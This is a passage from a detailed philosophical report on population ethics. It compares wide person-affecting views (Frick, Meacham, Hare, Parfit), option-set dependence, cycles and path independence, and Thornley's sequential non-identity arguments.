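Cycles return when different outcomes fill different roles. In a variant of Parfit's case, the only children of three couples replace Tom, Dick and Harry, and each outcome leaves one couple childless. If we compare only the roles that both outcomes fill, each outcome is worse than one of the others, just as before. Comparing whoever fills a role solves the problem of outcomes containing different people, but not the problem of outcomes filling different roles or different numbers of roles.

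The verdict can also depend on how we describe the roles. Suppose a woman will have two children. One option gives the elder 10 and the younger 4, and the other gives the elder 5 and the younger 10. If we compare the children by birth order, each option is better for one child. If we instead match the better-off child in one option with the better-off child in the other, and likewise the worse-off, the second option is better for one and worse for neither. "Your child" is a natural role when there is one child, but a distant population has no equally natural roles.

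Hare has since argued for concern about strangers in other ways. In *The Ethics of Morphing* (2009), he argues, roughly, that between any two people there is a series of possible people, each so similar to the one before that they could be the same person. If every step makes things a little better for someone, a benevolent person prefers each step to the one before, and so by transitivity prefers the last person to the first. The intermediate people need not be available options, so a preference reached this way does not depend on the option set. The argument supports preferring Bobby to Amy, but not preferring Bobby to no one. It also relies on transitivity, which a defender of cyclic verdicts would dispute.

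His 2013 book, *The Limits of Kindness*, treats the non-identity problem as a case of not knowing whom we will help, according to a review. For example, a rower can go right to save one stranger, or left to save a different stranger half an hour later. If anyone is as likely to be on one side as the other, going right gives everyone better prospects. This reasoning seems less helpful to an agent that knows exactly which person each option would create.

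### Reasons that apply only if someone is created

Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, compares creating a person with making a promise. If we make a promise, we have a reason to keep it, but we have no reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, he argues, our reasons to make a person's life go well are conditional on her existence. We have a reason to ensure that *if* we create someone, her life is worth living. This conditional reason implies both halves of the Asymmetry. We can comply with it by giving her a good life or by creating no one, but if her life would be miserable whatever we did, we can comply only by not creating her.

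The wide verdict needs a further principle, which Frick calls the Selection Requirement. If an agent can create either of two people whose lives would be worth living, it has a reason to create the better-off one rather than the other, if it creates anyone at all. Frick calls this reason "merely contrastive" because it favours creating Bobby, the better-off person, over creating Amy, but doesn't favour creating Bobby over creating no one. Similarly, he says, if we could make a promise to one person and keep it only in part, or make the same kind of promise to another and keep it in full, we have a reason to make the second promise rather than the first, but we need not make either.

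Frick supports the Selection Requirement by saying that we have a reason to want the life of anyone we create to go as well as possible, so creating the happier child brings the world closer to what we have reason to want. But even Bobby's life could be better. If we create no one, nobody's life falls short of the ideal, so creating no one seems to bring the world closest. Frick denies that the Asymmetry commits us to opposing procreation, and the Selection Requirement avoids the problem by comparing only outcomes in which the agent creates somebody. That restriction is needed to protect neutrality, but the idea of getting closer to the ideal doesn't explain it.

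Other critics dispute the case for neutrality. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies with promising and justice fail, and rejects Frick's argument that we have no reason to create happy lives. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to produce valuable states with reasons that concern the people who have well-being. If these critics are right, the view loses much of its rationale, but its verdicts on option sets stay the same. Thornley's objection, that the rationale fails once Amy exists, concerns sequential choices.

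With all three options available, the Selection Requirement rules out creating Amy and leaves the agent free to create Bobby or no one. The dependence is milder than on Meacham's view, because the reason to prefer creating Bobby to creating Amy is the same whether or not the agent can also create no one. A contrastive reason compares only two outcomes, so in Ross's case the reason to prefer option 2 for Anne's sake remains when the terrible option 3 is added. The Selection Requirement alone gives the agent no reason to switch to option 1.

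### Betterness within a choice

Frick goes further by deriving the relative goodness of outcomes from reasons. On his account, one available outcome is better than another in a given choice situation if and only if, and because, a fully informed agent would have most reason, all things considered, to bring it about rather than the other. Parfit instead starts with how good outcomes are and then asks what we should do. Since reasons can depend on what else is available, Frick holds that betterness can too, and he rejects the principle that irrelevant alternatives never affect the comparison of two outcomes.

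Frick's definition has the advantage that an agent never has to believe it would make things worse by doing what it has most reason to do. But we also compare events that nobody can influence. An earthquake that kills five people seems better than one that kills ten, even if nobody could have caused or prevented either. Frick's definition doesn't cover this comparison because it applies only to outcomes available in a choice, whereas Parfit's account covers it directly.

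Frick wants the account to solve Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. Suppose ten people exist, and the agent has these options:

| Option | The ten existing people | Ten new people |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 100 each | do not exist |
| Add | 100 each | 40 each |
| Add and share | 80 each | 80 each |

Adding seems no worse than leaving things alone, and adding and sharing seems better than merely adding. But adding and sharing also seems worse than leaving things alone. Frick argues for this last judgement by saying that the existing people lose 20 each, which makes things worse, and that the new lives do not make up for this loss because creating happy people does not make the world better. If betterness is transitive, the three judgements are inconsistent, because the last two imply that adding is worse than leaving things alone.

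Frick replies that all three judgements are, in a sense, correct, and that this poses no serious threat to transitivity. On one reading, each judgement belongs to a different choice between two options, so no single choice involves all three. That removes the contradiction but doesn't make the agent's choices more stable. Suppose that merely adding also raises the existing people to 101. The agent now has a reason to add rather than leave things alone. It should still add and share rather than merely add, and leave things alone rather than add and share. These pairwise verdicts form a strict cycle, and Meacham's view gives the same three verdicts with these numbers.

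Frick (2020), in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry*, describes his theory as a middle way between narrow theories and "totalist or wide-person affecting" ones, using "wide" much as Parfit does. In the sense used in this report, his view is wide, so it faces the conflict with alpha and beta. So do Meacham's view and, once we add neutrality, Hare's comparison of roles. The later arguments about stable agency threaten these three views. Parfit's principles avoid the conflict by making existence a benefit, so arguments that rely on neutrality do not apply to them, although some ways of completing the Wide Dual Principle produce cycles of their own.

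| View | Keeps neutrality? | Depends on the option set? | Can pairwise verdicts cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meacham's harm minimisation | Yes | Yes, including the amount of harm in each option | Yes |
| Parfit's Wide Dual Principle | No | Ranking of outcomes: no; permissible acts: sometimes | No, if betterness is intrinsic as he claims; some completions do cycle |
| Hare's comparison of roles | Compatible with it | Ranking within one role: no; permissible acts: yes, if neutrality is added | Yes, when outcomes fill different roles |
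| Frick's conditional reasons | Yes | Yes, for permissible acts and for betterness | Yes, across separate choices between two options |

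## Why pairwise verdicts cycle, and what it takes to choose anyway

Pairwise verdicts can cycle because the people who count in a comparison depend on which two outcomes we compare. Meacham has a case in which we can follow this group by group. It has the same shape as Frick's choice between leaving things alone, adding people, and adding and sharing:

- W1: ten people at 10;
- W2: ten people at 10 and ten more at 5;
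- W3: twenty people at 9.

### Three populations, two at a time

Suppose the agent can choose only W1 or W2. This case is the somewhat-happy addition with ten times as many people. The people at 5 have no counterparts in W1, and nobody falls short in either outcome, so the agent may choose either.

If the options are W2 and W3, everyone has a counterpart, because both contain twenty people. In W2, ten people have 5 and could have had 9, so W2 does 40 units of harm. In W3, ten people have 9 and could have had 10, so W3 does 10 units of harm. The agent must choose W3.

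If the options are W1 and W3, ten of the people in W3 have counterparts in W1 at 10, and each falls 1 short of that. The other ten have no counterparts, so they have no shortfall. Choosing W3 therefore does 10 units of harm and choosing W1 does none, so the agent must choose W1.

| Option set | Harm of W1 | Harm of W2 | Harm of W3 | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {W1, W2} | 0 | 0 | – | W1 and W2 |
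| {W2, W3} | – | 40 | 10 | W3 |
| {W1, W3} | 0 | – | 10 | W1 |
| {W1, W2, W3} | 0 | 40 | 10 | W1 |

The verdicts cycle because the welfare of the ten extra people counts in some comparisons but not in others. They exist in both W2 and W3, so their gain of 4 each counts in favour of W3 and outweighs the loss of 1 each to the others. When we compare W3 with W1, where they don't exist, their good lives count for nothing, because the view gives no weight to creating people. A total utilitarian counts their welfare in every comparison and ranks the three outcomes by their totals of 100, 150 and 180, so no cycle can arise. Cycles can arise on a view that is neutral about creating people but gives weight to how well they live when they exist in both outcomes.

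### The contradiction

Each verdict concerns a different choice, and Boonin argued in 1996 that the verdicts don't conflict if we read them as claims about what to choose from each pair. We get a contradiction only if we add a principle that carries verdicts from one option set to another.

Meacham takes his principle from decision theory, where the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires an agent's preference between two options to stay the same whatever else is available. His own view concerns what is permissible, not what to prefer, so he restates the principle in those terms. For any two options X and Y:

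- if both are permissible in some option set, then in every option set that contains them, either both are permissible or neither is;
- if X is permissible and Y is not in some option set that contains them, then Y is impermissible in every option set that contains them.

This is the deontic independence condition. Stewart points out in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics* that it amounts to Sen's alpha and beta combined. Meacham proves that a moral theory satisfies it exactly when an agent who always preferred what the theory prescribes could satisfy the original principle about preferences.

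Now suppose that all three outcomes are available.

1. W3 is permissible and W2 is not when they are the only options. So W2 is impermissible in the full set.
2. W1 and W2 are both permissible when they are the only options. So in the full set either both are permissible or neither is. W2 is not, so W1 is not.
3. W1 is permissible and W3 is not when they are the only options. So W3 is impermissible in the full set.

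No option is left. If some option is always permissible, the three pairwise verdicts and the independence condition can't all be right.

Adjusting the verdicts slightly doesn't remove the contradiction. One might hold instead that the agent must choose W2 over W1, or that it may choose either W1 or W3, but Meacham checks all four combinations and finds a contradiction in each. If W1 and W3 are both permissible as a pair, for example, then in the full set W3 is permissible only if W1 is, and W1 only if W2 is. But W2 is impermissible when W3 is available, so none of the three is permissible.

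### Which assumption to give up

In *Acts and Outcomes*, Parfit (1996) thought we might have to give up one of the verdicts. He says the two hardest to deny are, in Meacham's labels, that W2 is not worse than W1 and that W3 is better than W2. It then seems that W3 is not worse than W1, although everyone in W3 is worse off than everyone in W1. Parfit found this hard to believe, and repeating the argument with ever larger populations leads to the repugnant conclusion. Perfectionists instead deny that W3 is better than W2, because they hold that the best things in life matter more than equality or total welfare, but this is hard to maintain here because the best lives fall only from 10 to 9.

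Temkin gives up transitivity instead. According to Ross's *Rethinking the person-affecting principle* (2015), Temkin's reason is a principle much like the person-affecting restriction: one outcome can be better than another only if someone fares better in it. This threatens transitivity because the people who could fare better change from one pair of outcomes to the next. Ross argues that all of Temkin's versions of the principle face serious problems, and proposes a replacement in the same spirit.

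Meacham keeps the pairwise verdicts and gives up independence of the option set. He and Temkin both deny that any relation of "better, all things considered" is at once transitive, independent of the option set, and directly tied to what we ought to do. Temkin rejects transitivity, and Meacham rejects one of the other two properties.

An agent that gives up transitivity and keeps fixed pairwise comparisons cannot determine from them which of the three outcomes to choose. An agent that gives up independence instead has a complete ranking for each option set. When all three outcomes are available, W1 ranks first with a harm of 0, W3 second with 10 and W2 last with 40. The agent can choose easily from this ranking, but it needs a new one whenever its options change.

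A critic may object that W2 is just W1 with ten happy people added, so W2 should be permissible whenever W1 is. Meacham replies that this is compelling only when there are no other options, and in that case his view agrees. The critic has to assume something like independence to extend the claim to larger option sets.

The proof is why Meacham counts violating independence as a strength, but his view also violates it where no verdicts conflict. In a case he credits to James Patten, the agent can:

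- create no one;
- create two people, at 5 and 10;
- create two different people, at 6 and 9.

When only two of these options are available, both are permissible. When all three are available, each way of creating two people does 1 unit of harm, because one leaves a person at 5 who could have had 6, and the other leaves a person at 9 who could have had 10. Creating no one does no harm, so the agent must create no one.

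Meacham grants that this looks odd, and suggests that it does because we are still relying on independence without noticing. He compares it with a choice between creating no one, creating two people with welfare 5 and 10, and creating two people with welfare 10 and 20. There, too, creating either pair is permissible if the only alternative is creating no one, but nobody thinks it is still permissible to create the pair at 5 and 10 when the agent could create the pair at 10 and 20.

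The two cases don't seem similar enough to support the comparison. In one, the pair at 10 and 20 is clearly better than the pair it rules out, and the agent may choose it. In Patten's case, each pair has a total welfare of 15 and rules out the other, so the agent may not choose either. The contradiction proof gives us no reason to accept that verdict, since the pairwise verdicts were already consistent.

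### Describing the options more finely

One can also avoid the contradiction by denying that the same outcome ever appears in two option sets. On this view, W2 with W3 available is a different outcome from W2 without it. Meacham draws this defence from Roberts's (2003) *Is the Person-Affecting Intuition Paradoxical?*, which answers charges of inconsistency from Temkin and Broome.

An example from Roberts (2018), in *Modal Ethics*, suggests why the description of an outcome might need to include the alternatives. In one outcome, one group has 11 each and a second group has 1 each. In the other, the first group has 10 each and the second never exists. Roberts thinks we can't yet judge whether the first outcome is worse, or whether choosing it is wrong, without knowing whether there are other alternatives. Leaving the second group at 1 looks callous if a third option would give them 8 each with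 little loss to others, but not if 1 is the most they could have had.

Meacham does not rely on this defence, because under it no pattern of choice would violate the independence condition. Even Morgenbesser could use it to defend his switch from apple to blueberry, by saying that apple pie when cherry is available is a different dish from apple pie when cherry isn't.

Stewart raises a similar worry about giving the agent a separate ranking for each option set. Whatever the agent chooses, we can construct a ranking for each option set that places what it chose above what it rejected. Each of these rankings is transitive, and together they fit all the agent's choices. So we can't predict anything about how an agent will behave from the bare claim that it has a transitive ranking for each option set.

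A defender could describe outcomes using only features that matter morally. Stewart reads Frick as suggesting that an outcome like W2 is unjust if W3 was available, because the better-off people could have shared. This gives the agent a reason, which Morgenbesser lacked, to treat W2 differently when W3 is available. But philosophers have not agreed on which features belong in a description. The injustice in W2 also doesn't explain why the agent should choose W1, where the people who would have suffered it never exist.

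### Choosing from a cycle

Thomas accepts the intransitivity and looks for a rule that turns pairwise verdicts into a choice. When he says that we "ought to choose X over Y", he means that we ought to choose X if X and Y are the only options. In his main example, Adam exists whatever the agent does, but Eve and Cain may not:

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 | does not exist | does not exist |
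| Act 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Act 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

We ought to choose Act 2 over Act 1, because it is better for Adam and the new people would have good lives. We ought to choose Act 3 over Act 2, because the same people exist in both and their total welfare rises from 315 to 345. On views like Meacham's, we also ought to choose Act 1 over Act 3, because Act 3 costs Adam 5 and the new lives don't make up for his loss. These verdicts form a strict cycle, so each option is beaten by another.

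Thomas wants a rule that copes with such cycles and still satisfies what he calls the Condorcet Criterion, which says that if one option beats every other in pairwise choices, we ought to choose it. Meacham's view violates this criterion in the case of Anne and Bob. Option 2 beats each of the others in a pairwise choice, but the agent must choose option 1 when all three are available. Thomas calls such a case "improvable life avoidance". In a forthcoming article in *Analysis*, Thornley argues that two other complaint-based theories, from Horton and Abelard Podgorski, face an especially acute version of the problem.

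Majorities in pairwise votes can also form cycles, and Thomas adapts "beatpath", a method Markus Schulze devised for elections. Thomas replaces the size of a majority with the strength of the reasons for choosing one option over another. The method has four steps.

1. For each pair of options, decide which we ought to choose and how strong the reasons are. If either is permissible, the strength is zero.
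2. Find chains of options in which we ought to choose each option over the one before. A chain is only as strong as its weakest step.
3. X defeats Y if the strongest chain from Y to X is stronger than the strongest chain from X to Y.
4. An option is permissible if no other option defeats it.

In Adam's case, one of Thomas's theories assigns strength 5 to the reasons for Act 2 over Act 1, 30 to those for Act 3 over Act 2, and 5 to those for Act 1 over Act 3. The chain from Act 2 to Act 3 has strength 30, and the only chain back, through Act 1, has strength 5, so Act 3 defeats Act 2. Between Acts 1 and 3, and between Acts 1 and 2, the strongest chains have strength 5 in both directions. Acts 1 and 3 are therefore permissible and Act 2 is not. Meacham's view permits only Act 1, which does 5 units of harm, compared with 40 for Act 2 and 10 for Act 3.

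Schulze proved that defeat is transitive within any option set, so a finite set always contains a permissible option. But the method requires the strengths of reasons to be comparable, and Thomas says it is unclear how to extend it to reasons we can't weigh against each other.

### Why the strength of reasons matters

A simpler rule would look only at whether chains exist and let the agent choose anything in the cycle. Thomas rejects this rule because it permits pointless losses. To see how, add an Act 1−, which is like Act 1 except that Adam has 99. A chain leads from Act 1 through Acts 2 and 3 to Act 1−, since 99 is better for Adam than 95. The simpler rule therefore treats Acts 1 and 1− alike, although one is just a worse version of the other. On Thomas's rule, that chain has strength 4 and the chain from Act 1− through Acts 2 and 3 to Act 1 has strength 5, so Act 1 defeats Act 1−. (The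 trades in a money pump follow the same circle, one step at a time.)

Two other rules use the strengths of the pairwise verdicts more crudely. One selects the option whose worst pairwise loss is smallest. Thomas long found this rule attractive, but it can select an option that loses to every other option. If we add to the cycle an option in which only one person exists, with a slightly bad life, that option loses every comparison by a small margin, so the rule requires us to choose it.

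Another rule, Vong's, takes each option and adds up the margins by which the others beat it. Suppose three options form a cycle with equal margins, so that all of them are permissible. If we add a copy of one option that differs only in that the agent twitches her nose, the sums change and only one option remains permissible. Duplicating an option makes no difference on Thomas's rule.

We can apply the rule to the earlier cases by using the difference in harm as the strength of the reasons. The strength is then 30 for W3 over W2, 10 for W1 over W3, and zero between W1 and W2. A chain leads from W2 through W3 to W1, and none leads away from W1, so only W1 is permissible, as on Meacham's view. In Patten's case, the strengths are all zero, so the agent may choose any of the three options. In the case of Anne and Bob, the agent must choose option 2. Thomas's rule therefore avoids the two least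 attractive results of comparing everyone with a single peak.

The rule doesn't remove option-set dependence. W2 is permissible when W1 is the only alternative and impermissible when W3 is added. The rule also violates alpha in Adam's case, because Act 3 is permissible in the full set but not when Act 1 is the only alternative. The three pairwise verdicts form a strict cycle, so no rule that respects them could avoid this violation.

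### When the order of comparison matters

Thomas's rule looks at all the options together. An agent with a large number of options may instead want to consider a few at a time and discard the losers. It can do so safely if its choices satisfy path independence:

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

S ∪ T is the set of everything in S or T. The left-hand side is what the agent may choose when all these options are available at once. On the right-hand side, the agent first narrows down S and T separately, then chooses among the options that remain. Path independence requires the same result either way.

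The pairwise verdicts on W1, W2 and W3 fail this requirement:

| Compared first | Survivors | Then compared | Permissible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 and W3 | W1 | W1 and W2 | W1 and W2 |
| W2 and W3 | W3 | W1 and W3 | W1 |
| W1 and W2 | W1 and W2 | all three | W1 |

If the agent compares W1 and W3 first, W3 drops out. The agent then no longer considers any outcome in which the people at 5 in W2 would have 9, so the harm of W2 falls from 40 to 0. W2 becomes permissible, although it is the most harmful outcome when all three are considered. The agent has not acted between the two comparisons, and the world has not changed. The agent could avoid the mistake by still counting W3 when measuring harm, even after rejecting it.

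A strict cycle makes matters worse, because whoever sets the order of comparisons decides the result. In Adam's case, if the agent compares Acts 1 and 2 first and then compares the winner with the remaining act, it ends with Act 3. If it starts with Acts 2 and 3, it ends with Act 1, and if it starts with Acts 1 and 3, it ends with Act 2.

Stewart thinks the order in which we consider options is morally arbitrary, and warns that an agent whose verdicts depend on it can be manipulated. He also points out that path independence demands little. It is equivalent to alpha together with Aizerman's axiom, under which removing only impermissible options from a set never makes another impermissible option permissible. The verdicts on W1, W2 and W3 satisfy alpha but not Aizerman's axiom, because removing the impermissible W3 makes W2 permissible.

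The basic wide view satisfies path independence. An agent that may create no one or Bobby, but not Amy when Bobby is possible, reaches the same verdict whatever order it compares the options in. Stewart discusses a choice with this structure and shows that we can represent the agent with two rankings. One puts Bobby first, Amy second and no one third, and the other puts no one first, Bobby second and Amy third. The agent may choose the top available option in either ranking. So a wide view can depend on the option set, by violating beta, without depending on the order of comparison.

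### Stewart's paradox

The trouble returns when an agent can both add people and redistribute welfare. Stewart proves that path independence leads to the repugnant conclusion if we also accept two principles:

- **Mere addition.** If everyone would have a life worth living, adding people is permissible when the only alternative is not adding them.
- **Non-anti-egalitarianism.** An unequal population is impermissible when the only alternative is an equally large, perfectly equal population with higher total welfare.

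The proof uses Meacham's populations W1, W2 and W3. Mere addition makes W2 permissible against W1, and non-anti-egalitarianism makes W2 impermissible against W3. Suppose W3 is also impermissible against W1. Alpha then makes both W2 and W3 impermissible in the full set, which leaves only W1 permissible. Aizerman's axiom therefore makes W2 impermissible when W3 is removed, which contradicts mere addition. So W3 must be permissible against W1. If W1 contains blissful lives and W3 is a vast population of lives barely worth living, this is a form of the repugnant conclusion.

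Stewart's version of that conclusion is weaker than usual, since he requires only that the vast population be permissible. Some wide views can accept it. On what Thomas calls "soft" theories, additional good lives can offset a loss to other people but never outweigh it, so W1 and W3 are both permissible when they are the only options. With W2 impermissible in the full set, the verdicts follow the same pattern as in the choice between no one, Amy and Bobby, and are path independent. But these theories then permit the agent to choose a vast population of drab lives over a small blissful one.

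Even then, path dependence can return. In Adam's case, a soft theory permits both Act 1 and Act 3 when they are the only options, but requires Act 2 over Act 1 and Act 3 over Act 2. If the agent compares Acts 2 and 3 first, it eliminates Act 2, and Act 1 is then permissible. But if it applies Thomas's rule to all three acts together, only Act 3 is permissible, because a chain of requirements leads from Act 1 through Act 2 to Act 3 and none leads back.

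### Keeping only alpha

Cato (2024), in *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations*, first shows that two conditions weaker than path independence are enough to produce Stewart's paradox. One is a version of alpha limited to sets of two and three options. The other is that if two options are both permissible in some set, neither can become the only permissible option when more options are added. Adding W3 to W1 and W2 violates this second condition. So a defender can't escape the paradox by arguing that path independence is too demanding for very large option sets.

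But Cato also shows that the paradox disappears if we keep alpha and give up the rest of path independence. His example is a theory on which population X is strictly better than population Y in two circumstances:

- they are the same size and X has greater total welfare;
- X is smaller, X has higher average welfare, and Y isn't simply X with more people added.

An option is permissible if no available option is strictly better. The theory gives the same verdicts as Meacham's view on W1, W2 and W3, both in pairs and all together. It can't produce a strict cycle, because a strictly better population is never larger, so all the populations in a cycle would have to be the same size. The theory ranks populations of the same size by total welfare, and such a ranking can't contain a cycle.

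Cato's result also answers Stewart's worry that rankings tied to option sets don't constrain choice. A system of such rankings is nested if, whenever X is at least as good as Y in a larger set, X is also at least as good as Y in every smaller set that contains both. An agent's choices satisfy alpha exactly when some nested system of transitive rankings fits them. So an agent with nested, transitive rankings can rank options differently in each option set, but its choices must still satisfy alpha.

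Meacham's ranking by harm doesn't meet this constraint. In the case of Anne and Bob, option 1 ranks above option 2 when option 3 is available and below it when option 3 is not. The verdicts on W1, W2 and W3 happen to satisfy alpha, but the view as a whole does not, so Cato's defence of Frick's verdicts does not extend to it.

Cato's own theory has serious drawbacks for anyone with person-affecting sympathies. Suppose the ten better-off people in W2 had 11 instead of 10. W2 would no longer be W1 with people added, and its average would be 8 against 10 for W1, so the agent would have to choose W1. Making ten people better off would turn a permissible addition into a wrong one. The theory also permits adding a miserable person to W1, because the result is still W1 with someone added. Cato notes that if one person exists at 97, the theory implies that we should add one person at −1 rather than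 three people at 1. He avoids this last result by comparing the worst-off person in each population instead of the average, but the other two results remain.

Some of these faults are specific to this theory, and a better one might keep alpha without them. But it would still have to give up one of the three strict verdicts in Adam's case. Cato's theory gives up the requirement to choose Act 2 over Act 1, because it never requires choosing the larger population. Thomas mentions another theory that keeps transitivity and the Asymmetry in the same way. Under that theory, the agent never has to create extra people, however happy they would be and however much their existence would help those who exist anyway.

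## When the same choice is made in two steps

In the examples about the order of comparison, the agent finished thinking before acting. But an agent must often act before it reaches its later choices. For example, a couple has one child and decides years later whether to have a second, or a government approves one new town and votes on the next a decade later. Thornley uses a case of this kind, Two-Shot Non-Identity, to argue against every wide view.

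The agent first decides, irreversibly, whether to create Amy at welfare 1 or create no one. It then decides whether to create Bobby at welfare 100 or create no one. Neither decision affects anybody else. Neutrality permits either option in each decision taken separately, so the agent may create Amy and may decline to create Bobby. But an agent that does both ends up with Amy at 1 and no Bobby, an outcome that a wide view forbids choosing when the agent must pick between Amy and Bobby in a single decision.

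In a version with levers, the left lever controls whether Amy exists and the right lever controls whether Bobby does. Both start in the up position, and the agent decides about the left one first.

| Left lever | Right lever | Who will exist |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Bobby at 100 |
| Down | Up | Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100 |
| Up | Down | No one |
| Down | Down | Amy at 1 |

If somebody lashes the levers together, the agent can only pull both or neither. This removes the two middle rows, and the agent faces One-Shot Non-Identity again, where a wide view forbids pulling both. With the levers separate, the agent can still pull both with the same result, and a defender of a wide view has to decide whether that is wrong too.

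The PhilArchive entry for Thornley's working paper lists no journal, and a revised abstract now describes the problem for wide views as a trilemma. The direct replies considered below are informal and come from a fellow philosopher and from online discussion.

### Judging each choice on its own

On a *permissive* wide view, the agent may always create the worse-off person and later decline to create the better-off one. Each choice gets the same verdict it would get on its own, so the agent never needs to know what it chose earlier.

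This seems to give up the case that made wide views attractive, that of Parfit's 14-year-old girl. If she could have both children, she never chooses between them at a single moment. She decides at 14 whether to have a child and at 21 whether to have another, and a permissive view lets her have the first and decline the second. Parfit does not specify whether she could have both, but Thornley expects that many people would still object if she could.

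Permissive views do better in large-scale cases. A community that uses up its resources usually cannot decide later to create the people who would have lived if it had conserved them. Its choice is much closer to the one with the lashed levers, so it can still be wrong on a permissive view.

The more serious problem is that a permissive view's verdict depends on whether the levers are tied together. The view allows the agent to pull the left lever and then the right one, but forbids pulling both at once if they are tied. The rope makes no difference to how well Amy's or Bobby's life would go. An agent that wanted to create only Amy could make doing so permissible by untying the levers.

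### Letting the first choice bind the second

A *restrictive* wide view forbids the agent to create the worse-off person and then decline to create the better-off one, whether or not the levers are roped together. The agent's obligations therefore depend on their past choices. On this view, a parent who had Amy must now have Bobby, even if several decades have passed. People drawn to person-affecting views because those views leave them free not to have children are unlikely to welcome this.

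Thornley imagines a friend who asks you for moral advice about having a child. You would expect to ask how well the child's life is likely to go and how having the child would affect existing people. On a restrictive view, you must also ask about every child your friend has had or decided against. If one of your friend's children has a worse life than the new child would have, your friend must have the new child.

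The order can also be reversed. Suppose your friend once declined to create a child at welfare level 101 and can now create Bobby at 100. A restrictive view forbids having Bobby, because across the two choices your friend would have created the worse-off of two possible people. It forbids this even though Bobby's life would be wonderful, his existence would harm nobody, and the slightly happier child never existed.

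A defender might answer that neutrality applies only when all else is equal, and that all else is not equal for someone with this history. That makes the view consistent, but it reduces the freedom that neutrality was meant to protect. Such unwelcome duties may also arise from the available options, not only from past choices. According to *The Parent Trap* (2025), if permissibility depends on which options are available, the presence of impermissible options can oblige someone to create a happy person, even when doing so is worse for her.

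Restrictive views come in two forms. On one, the first choice makes the second wrong. On the other, each act is permissible but the sequence is not. Philosophers have also considered this idea for agents whose degrees of belief are ranges instead of single numbers. Under the second form, Amy's parent has no duty to have Bobby, but she gets little guidance. She may decline to have Bobby, yet declining completes a sequence she should have avoided.

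### Foresight and intention

*Intermediate* views forbid the sequence in some circumstances and allow it in others. Thornley considers two. On the first, something is wrong with creating Amy and later declining to create Bobby if and only if the agent foresaw, when it created Amy, that it would be able to create Bobby. On the second, something is wrong if and only if the agent already intended to decline when it created Amy.

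The foresight version handles some cases well. Suppose the man with two batches of sperm believes that the good one is lost, has a child from the other, and then hears that the laboratory has found the good batch. It seems fine for him to decide that one child is enough. He had bad luck, and none of his choices looks wrong.

But foresight does not always seem to make the difference. If your friend knew at 25 that she would be able to have a happier child at 40, it still sounds odd to tell her at 40 that she must have that child. The intention version faces a more general doubt. Thornley accepts that intentions often affect how much we should blame someone, but doubts that they ever affect what the person may do. Philosophers who think intentions affect permissibility usually have in mind good or bad intentions, such as meaning to help or to hurt, and an intention not to have a second child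 is neither good nor bad.

One defence of intermediate views is to imagine that Amy and Bobby could advise the agent without knowing which of them would have the life at 1 and which the life at 100. If they thought it good to exist, they would ask the agent to create both. If they cared only about avoiding bad lives, they might be content with neither, and as a compromise they might accept only the life at 100. Neither would ask for only the life at 1. An agent that creates only that life, when it could easily have done otherwise, seems not to have considered possible people at all. This complaint weakens as the alternatives take more effort, so a woman who badly wants a child at 20 need not wait fifteen years for a technology that would give her a happier one.

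This explains well why we might think less of the agent. It explains less well whether the agent's choices are permissible, because a thoughtful agent could take the same two steps for its own reasons, with the same results for Amy and Bobby.

### The argument by contradiction

Thornley gives a general argument that no intermediate view can avoid the difficulty. Its premises are some wide view and the claim that permissibility depends neither on whether the levers are lashed together nor on past choices.

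1. With the levers lashed together, pulling both creates Amy at 1 instead of Bobby at 100. On a wide view, this is wrong.
2. Lashing makes no difference to permissibility. So pulling both levers is also wrong when they are separate.
3. So if the agent has already pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
4. Past choices make no difference to permissibility. So it is wrong to pull the right lever even if the agent has not pulled the left one.
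5. To pull the right lever is to decline to create Bobby. So the agent must create Bobby, whatever it did before.
6. But neutrality permits the agent not to create Bobby, and every wide view includes neutrality.

Thornley concludes that anyone who keeps a wide view must let permissibility depend on lashing or on past choices.

The third step needs more support. A sequence can be wrong because of how it begins. If someone who cannot swim pushes a stranger into a lake and then stays on the bank, the push is wrong, but staying on the bank adds no further wrong. Similarly, when an agent creates only Amy, the wrong act might be creating her, given what the agent was going to do next. Suppose that pulling the left lever is wrong if the agent will go on to pull the right one, and that pulling the right lever second is never wrong. Then pulling both levers involves wrongdoing whether or not they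 are lashed together, the permissibility of the second choice doesn't depend on the first, and the agent has no duty to create Bobby.

This avoids the contradiction by making permissibility depend on *future* choices. This has its own drawback, since Amy's life is the same whether or not Bobby follows. But permissibility often depends on what someone will do later. For example, whether it is wrong to take in a neighbour's dog depends on whether you are going to feed it. The comparison isn't perfect, because an unfed dog goes hungry and nobody in Two-Shot Non-Identity suffers in that way.

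### One act or two

Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, gives a reason to think it strange for lashing to matter. He draws on Michael Huemer's principle that whether something is permissible cannot depend on whether it counts as one act or two. Suppose we ought to press one button and then another. Adelstein argues that it would be absurd to refuse to press a third button that lowers a paperclip onto the first and then the second.

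Olle Risberg, whose reply Thornley reports, points out that besides joining the two movements, the rope removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Perhaps the agent may create only Amy when those options are available, but not when they are missing. This has some appeal, because one rationale for the wide verdict was that somebody would exist whatever the agent did, which is true only when the levers are lashed together.

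Thornley answers with a case in which the agent makes a single choice among four buttons:

- create only Amy, at 1;
- create only Bobby, at 100;
- create both;
- create neither.

The agent can also create both people or neither, so Risberg's reply implies that the agent may create only Amy. Thornley concedes that this doesn't contradict the definition of a wide view, which covers only cases where the agent must create one person or the other. But it goes against the spirit of such a view. If we should not create Amy when we could have created Bobby, it is hard to see why adding two more buttons would make it permissible. Risberg's reply also violates alpha, since creating only Amy would be permissible in the set of four options but impermissible in the set of two.

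### Judging the whole plan in advance

A different reply, from online discussion of the argument, agrees with Thornley about the four buttons. Under this reply, the agent must consider its present and future choices together before it starts. Any plan that ends with only Amy is impermissible if some available plan ends with only Bobby, and other plans are permissible by default. The agent may therefore plan to create both people, only Bobby or no one. It may not plan to create only Amy, whether it faces the four buttons, the lashed levers or the separate levers.

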